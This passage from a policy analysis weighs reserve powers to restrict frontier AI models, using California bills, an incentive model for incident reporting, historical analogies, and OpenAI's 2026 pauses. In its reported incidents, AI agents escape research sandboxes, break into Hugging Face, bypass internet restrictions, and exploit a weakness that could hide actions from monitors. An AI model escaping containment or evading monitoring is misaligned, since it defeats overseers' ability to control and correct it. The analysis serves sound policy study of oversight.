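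The prohibition on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk would not have applied, because it covered only uses "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The duty to assess a model's dangers first had the same exemption. To enforce either one, the attorney general would have had to show that the evaluation was unreasonable. The yearly audits would have started in 2026, but the first might not have been finished by July.

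Wiener is therefore probably right that the bill would have covered the incident, but that does not mean it would have prevented it. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI came closer to claiming prevention when he argued to Mission Local that the bill would have led to audits and other measures against such incidents. Whether audits would have helped depends on how well auditors would have done a job that nobody had done before.

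### Five arguments about timing

Newsom's objection to early rules has three steps:

1. Nobody can yet measure catastrophic risks from AI reliably.
2. Rules based on poor measurements will burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones.
3. Better measurements will arrive if lawmakers wait.

The last step is the weakest, because developers hold most of the evidence and waiting does not make them share it. The first two are good reasons not to write detailed technical standards into a statute. They are weaker objections to a reserve power, because officials would need evidence about one model when they used the power, not about all future models when Congress passed it. Their tests might still be poor by then, so some orders would be mistaken. The first order should therefore be short and open to quick review.

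Supporters of early action worry more about the harm that waiting could allow:

1. The first serious incident may cause harm that nobody can undo, for example if a model copies itself to places where nobody can find it.
2. Congress takes months or years to pass a law.
3. A power enacted after that incident would come too late to limit its harm.

This reasoning also counts against a reserve power that officials can use only after an incident, like the one the AI Kill Switch Act proposes. It favours a power that a near miss can trigger, and containment duties that apply from the start of training. Justifying a general ban would require some estimate of how likely the irreversible harm is, because almost any new technology carries a small chance of disaster. So far, companies have contained the incidents of 2026. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", but nobody knows how many contained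 incidents would precede an irreversible one.

Another argument for acting early concerns the quality of the law:

1. After a disaster, legislators face pressure to act within weeks.
2. Hurried drafters skip hearings and use whatever text is available.
3. A law written beforehand will therefore be better designed.

Hurry can produce bad law, but calm drafting has not worked well for AI either. California had a year to write SB 53, and its incident definition arguably missed the first major case. A crisis can also supply the votes for a bill that legislators drafted carefully beforehand. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and his bill was in trouble until news of birth defects caused by thalidomide reached Americans in 1962. Congress passed it within months, and since then drug makers have had to prove that new medicines work.

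Supporters of AI legislation can't rely on an incident to get it passed, because legislators may do nothing afterward as easily as they may do too much. More than four months after the Hugging Face attack, Congress has enacted neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act.

Civil-liberties groups have long warned about emergency powers of every kind:

1. An emergency power needs broad wording, because nobody can foresee the emergency.
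2. Officials can stretch broad wording to serve other aims.
3. Legislatures rarely take powers back.

The USA PATRIOT Act was signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government relied on one of its provisions, Section 215, to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this. But Section 215 had an expiry date, and it lapsed in 2020 when Congress did not renew it. Congress could likewise make an AI emergency power lapse after, say, five years.

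Even if the law includes no specific power to restrict AI models, the government can still restrict them under other laws. In June 2026 it had no AI statute to use against Anthropic's models, so it used export controls, with less court review than the FRONTIER Act would provide. A narrow power could protect companies better than no power, if Congress also barred the government from using other laws for the same purpose.

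The last argument is about competition:

1. A restriction binds developers in one country.
2. Their foreign rivals keep working.
3. The rivals gain ground, and they may be less careful.

This is a serious objection to permanent limits, but a reserve power doesn't hurt competitiveness until officials use it, and the harm then depends on how long the order lasts. American executives also seem to fear pausing alone more than they fear a pause itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industrywide slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed it, according to Doan in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*.

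The objection is stronger for models that people can download. Lieu says his bill would not affect open-weight models, and officials are already debating whether to restrict Chinese ones such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. If the government suspended an American model, some of its customers could switch to a Chinese one that no order covered. But this applies only to models on sale, so stopping an unsafe test inside an American company would not send any customers abroad.

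### When a report can lead to a ban

Restriction powers can weaken the disclosure they depend on, because a developer whose report could lead to a ban has a reason to hide incidents or avoid looking for them.

If a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue, half of it from one model, a 45-day suspension of that model would cost it about $600 million in sales. The model might escape from a test and do no visible damage. If the government would suspend the model in 20% of cases where the developer reported such an escape, reporting would have an expected cost of $120 million.

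If the developer hides the escape, there is a 20% chance that someone else reveals it. The government would then trust the developer less, so the chance of a suspension rises to 50%, and the developer also pays a fine. Reporting is cheaper if

r × S < d × (h × S + F)

where S is the cost of a suspension, r is the chance of one after a report, d is the chance that someone discovers a hidden incident, h is the chance of a suspension after that discovery, and F is the fine. The table borrows fines from real laws and SB 1047, although SB 53 itself gives nobody the power to suspend a model.

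| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine (SB 53's maximum), 20% detection | $120 million | $60 million | Hide |
| $33 million fine (SB 1047, first violation), 20% detection | $120 million | $67 million | Hide |
| $300 million fine (EU maximum for this company), 20% detection | $120 million | $120 million | Equal |
| $1 million fine, 50% detection | $120 million | $151 million | Report |
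| $1 million fine, 20% detection, and a prompt report cuts the chance of suspension to 5% | $30 million | $60 million | Report |

SB 1047 set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For the hypothetical 69-day run, 10% is $33 million.

In this example, better detection encourages reporting more than a larger fine does. If the chance of detection is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $900 million for reporting to be cheaper than not reporting. Above 40%, reporting is cheaper even with no fine. Whistleblower protections, outside verifiers and tamper-proof logs all raise the chance of detection, which is a reason to enact them alongside any power to suspend a model.

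The last row of the table describes a form of safe harbour. Officials could promise a milder order if the developer reported the incident promptly and the danger had passed, though they could not promise to leave a dangerous model running in exchange for honesty.

A developer that doesn't monitor its tests can do better than one that hides what it finds, because it risks no fine for concealment. If outsiders would discover the escape 10% of the time, and half of those discoveries led to a suspension, its expected cost is $30 million. A developer that monitors its tests, finds the escape and reports it under the safe harbour pays the same $30 million plus the cost of monitoring, which can be large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors.

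A safe harbour therefore needs to be paired with a monitoring standard. If a developer with poor monitoring had a 50% chance of failing an audit and paying $100 million, its expected cost would rise to $80 million, and looking for incidents would probably be worthwhile.

The probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputation and employees' consciences, all of which favour reporting. It also treats a company as a single decision-maker. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the tests behind the July attack, and the team that noticed the first signs did not alert the right leaders. That looks more like poor organisation than an attempt to avoid a ban. Changing the penalties would fix such problems only if it led managers to organise the work better.

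### Three earlier restrictions

Regulators in other fields have faced the same choice after an accident or a near miss.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Three Mile Island | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | Crash in Indonesia, October 2018 | Similar valve failure in Ohio, September 1977 | Laboratory safety lapses, mid-2014 |
| US restriction began | 13 March 2019 | After the accident of 28 March 1979 | 17 October 2014 |
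| What stopped | Flights by the whole fleet | New operating licences | New federal funding for certain virus experiments |
| Restriction ended | 18 November 2020 | February 1980 | 19 December 2017 |
| Length | 20 months | 11 months | 38 months |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to ground aircraft long before the Boeing 737 MAX existed. When a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the agency sent pilots new instructions and let the planes fly while Boeing repaired the software. That December, the agency estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States did so two days after China.

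The FAA already had the power to ground the fleet without waiting for Congress, but officials did not use it after the first crash. They also lacked information, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. Regulators with a reserve power over AI would lack information too if developers' reports were incomplete.

The comparison with the 737 MAX grounding fails in several ways. A plane crash is obvious immediately, but OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended. Airlines could fly other planes while the MAX was grounded, and a grounded plane could not copy itself. The FAA had also certified the MAX before it flew, so the agency had established standards for deciding when the plane could return, while no comparable standards exist for a frontier model.

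A stuck valve and confused operators caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Almost the same sequence had begun 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but operators there caught it in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

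The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every reactor, so it could respond at once to the Three Mile Island accident. It stopped issuing operating licences, then issued one for low-power operation in February 1980 and one for full power that August. Reactors of the same make shut down for changes, and new rules improved operators' training, control rooms and emergency plans. The undamaged reactor at the site stayed closed until October 1985, which supports the worry that restrictions can outlast their cause. Critics also blame the new rules for the decline of nuclear construction, though orders for reactors had collapsed before the accident.

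Reactors are easier to regulate than AI models. The commission knew where each reactor was, and reactor designs changed so slowly that a repair it required in 1980 still made sense years later. A repair designed for one AI model may be obsolete within months.

Some gain-of-function experiments make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In 2014, after staff at a government laboratory were possibly exposed to live anthrax and others found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause first affected 18 projects, and officials later exempted several, including work on animal models needed to study MERS. The pause ended when the government published a system for reviewing such research,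 which officials then used to review only a handful of projects.

The 2014 funding pause shows how easily a broad definition can cover useful work, and how a temporary restriction can last for years while officials design its replacement. But the government needed no new law because it was paying for the research, and privately funded laboratories were free to continue. Frontier AI developers raise their own money, so officials could not stop a training run by withholding grants.

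In all three cases, the legal power or the control over funding existed before the incident. That is the best historical support for enacting a power to restrict AI models now. The FAA's delay and the three-year research pause are equally good reasons to specify when officials must consider using the power and when each restriction ends.

### What OpenAI did without an order

OpenAI restricted itself after July, although no US AI law required it to. It immediately paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, and later halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it said its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It also quarantined the weights of the research model behind the attack.

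The company had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of two levels in its voluntary safety framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised safeguards for models at that level during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model over its hacking abilities.

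OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI found that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

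The response to the next escape, on 20 September, fell short of this plan. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI permanently stopped training that model and began its 11-day pause on work with its most capable models.

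During this second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The statements quoted in the article do not mention the large run that OpenAI had held back in August.

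These measures were faster than any government order would have been, and they delayed work on the company's most important models by several weeks. But OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to restart, and announced the restart three weeks later. METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile reported other weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

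A legal power would have been most useful at that point, because an official could have required an independent verifier to repeat the escape tests before training resumed. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section would allow this only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the corrective orders planned for Trahan's rewrite might cover it. They could also apply to a company that chose not to pause after an escape.
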